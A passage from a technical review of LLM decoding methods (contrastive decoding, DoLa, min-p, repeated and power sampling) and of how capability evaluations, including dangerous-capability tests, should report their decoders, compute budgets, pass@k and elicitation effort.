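| Contrastive decoding | Reweights tokens by the expert's lead over an amateur | The amateur's predictions and a tuned strength | Survives against greedy decoding on GSM8K | Survives, 74.0% against 68.0% with 20 votes each | No fault found in text, but side effects explain most gains on images | Depends heavily on the amateur |
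| DoLa | Reweights tokens by their growth since an earlier layer | Labelled questions for choosing layers | Small gains on LLaMA, with a repetition penalty | Adds only 1% to 8% to decoding time | Halves the main TruthfulQA gain on LLaMA-7B | Mostly disappears |
| Min-p sampling | Removes tokens far below the top one | Only the cutoff setting | No clear gain in accuracy | No extra cost, and no general lead with equal tuning | One of 12 human comparisons stays significant | Little difference on most models |
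| Repeated sampling | Reweights nothing, selects by vote or answer key | None for a vote, the answers for pass@k | A vote usually beats one answer | Extra compute is the method itself | Mostly survives small hand checks, less so an automatic judge of reasoning | Similar in Llama and Qwen models |
| Power sampling | Reweights whole answers by their probability | Only the exponent | 2 to 5 points over low temperature on MATH500 | Mixed, since votes and simpler searches often come close | Repeat runs scored lower than the original | Survives on small models, but on Qwen3-8B clearly helps only in programming |

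The equal-compute test matters little for DoLa and min-p, which add almost no computation, but it is the main test for power sampling. The test for outside information matters most for contrastive decoding, because the amateur model has its own weights, and for repeated sampling scored by pass@k.

Pass@k translates into accuracy only when a checker can certify a correct answer, and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most tasks have no such checker.

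*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* defines the generation-verification gap as the difference between pass@k and the accuracy of the selected answers. The gap was 22.3 points in Gekhman and colleagues' test on factual questions, which used a majority vote, and 47.2 points on GSM8K in Wang and Xu's search, which used a trained classifier. On the strict view that a decoder must not know the answer, those points don't count toward what the models can deliver, even though the models can write the correct answers.

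### What an evaluation report should state

In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) argue that anyone who treats a benchmark score as evidence of capability is already assuming a theory of what capability is. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which researchers document and justify such assumptions. For decoding, the most important assumption to state is whether the conclusion concerns the weights with any practical decoder, the weights with one particular decoder, or the product that users receive.

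The most detailed published guidance concerns dangerous capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed in consultation with 23 experts, is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, a report should include, among other things, the exact model version, the methods used to elicit the answers, the number of runs with a measure of uncertainty, results under alternative conditions, and the findings that would falsify its conclusions. The standard covers the quality of the report, not of the test. McCaslin and colleagues say that many of its points apply in other fields.

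Applied to a claim about decoding, those requirements and the problems in the table suggest that a report should include:

- the decoder and all its settings, including the order in which the software applies them
- the number of settings tried for each method, and any labelled questions used to choose among them
- the tokens generated per answer, and the score of a majority vote at the same cost
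- accuracy under a selection rule that doesn't use the answer key, alongside pass@k
- the method for finding and grading the final answer, with a check on the reasoning where guessing is easy
- results on at least one other family of models

Harding and Sharadin argue that the same conditions can hold back one model more than another, so comparing models with the same decoder may be unfair. They recommend comparing each model under the conditions that suit it best, provided that its success there is not a coincidence. For decoders, this means giving each model an equal search over settings and reporting its score at the best ones, ideally measured on fresh questions so that luck in the search doesn't inflate it.

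Safety evaluators have to decide how hard to search. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends estimating what a motivated bad actor could achieve with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation at the time of use. It adds that there is no clear stopping point, because further improvement is always possible. Evaluators can make their stopping point clear by reporting how accuracy changes as the computation per question increases. Harding and Sharadin similarly suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by the amount of fine-tuning computation needed to bring it out.

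The choice between pass@k and selected accuracy also depends on whether the user can check the answers. Someone who can run a generated program to see whether it works can benefit from one success in a hundred attempts, while a user who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one gets only what the selection rule returns. An evaluation of hacking skills should therefore give pass@k more weight than an evaluation of medical advice to patients should.

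The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that it is hard to establish that a model lacks a capability, because success on a test depends heavily on which examples evaluators choose and how they ask the system to solve them. Evaluators who claim a model cannot do something should therefore list the prompts and decoders they tried, the number of draws under each, and the highest success rate consistent with the failures they observed.
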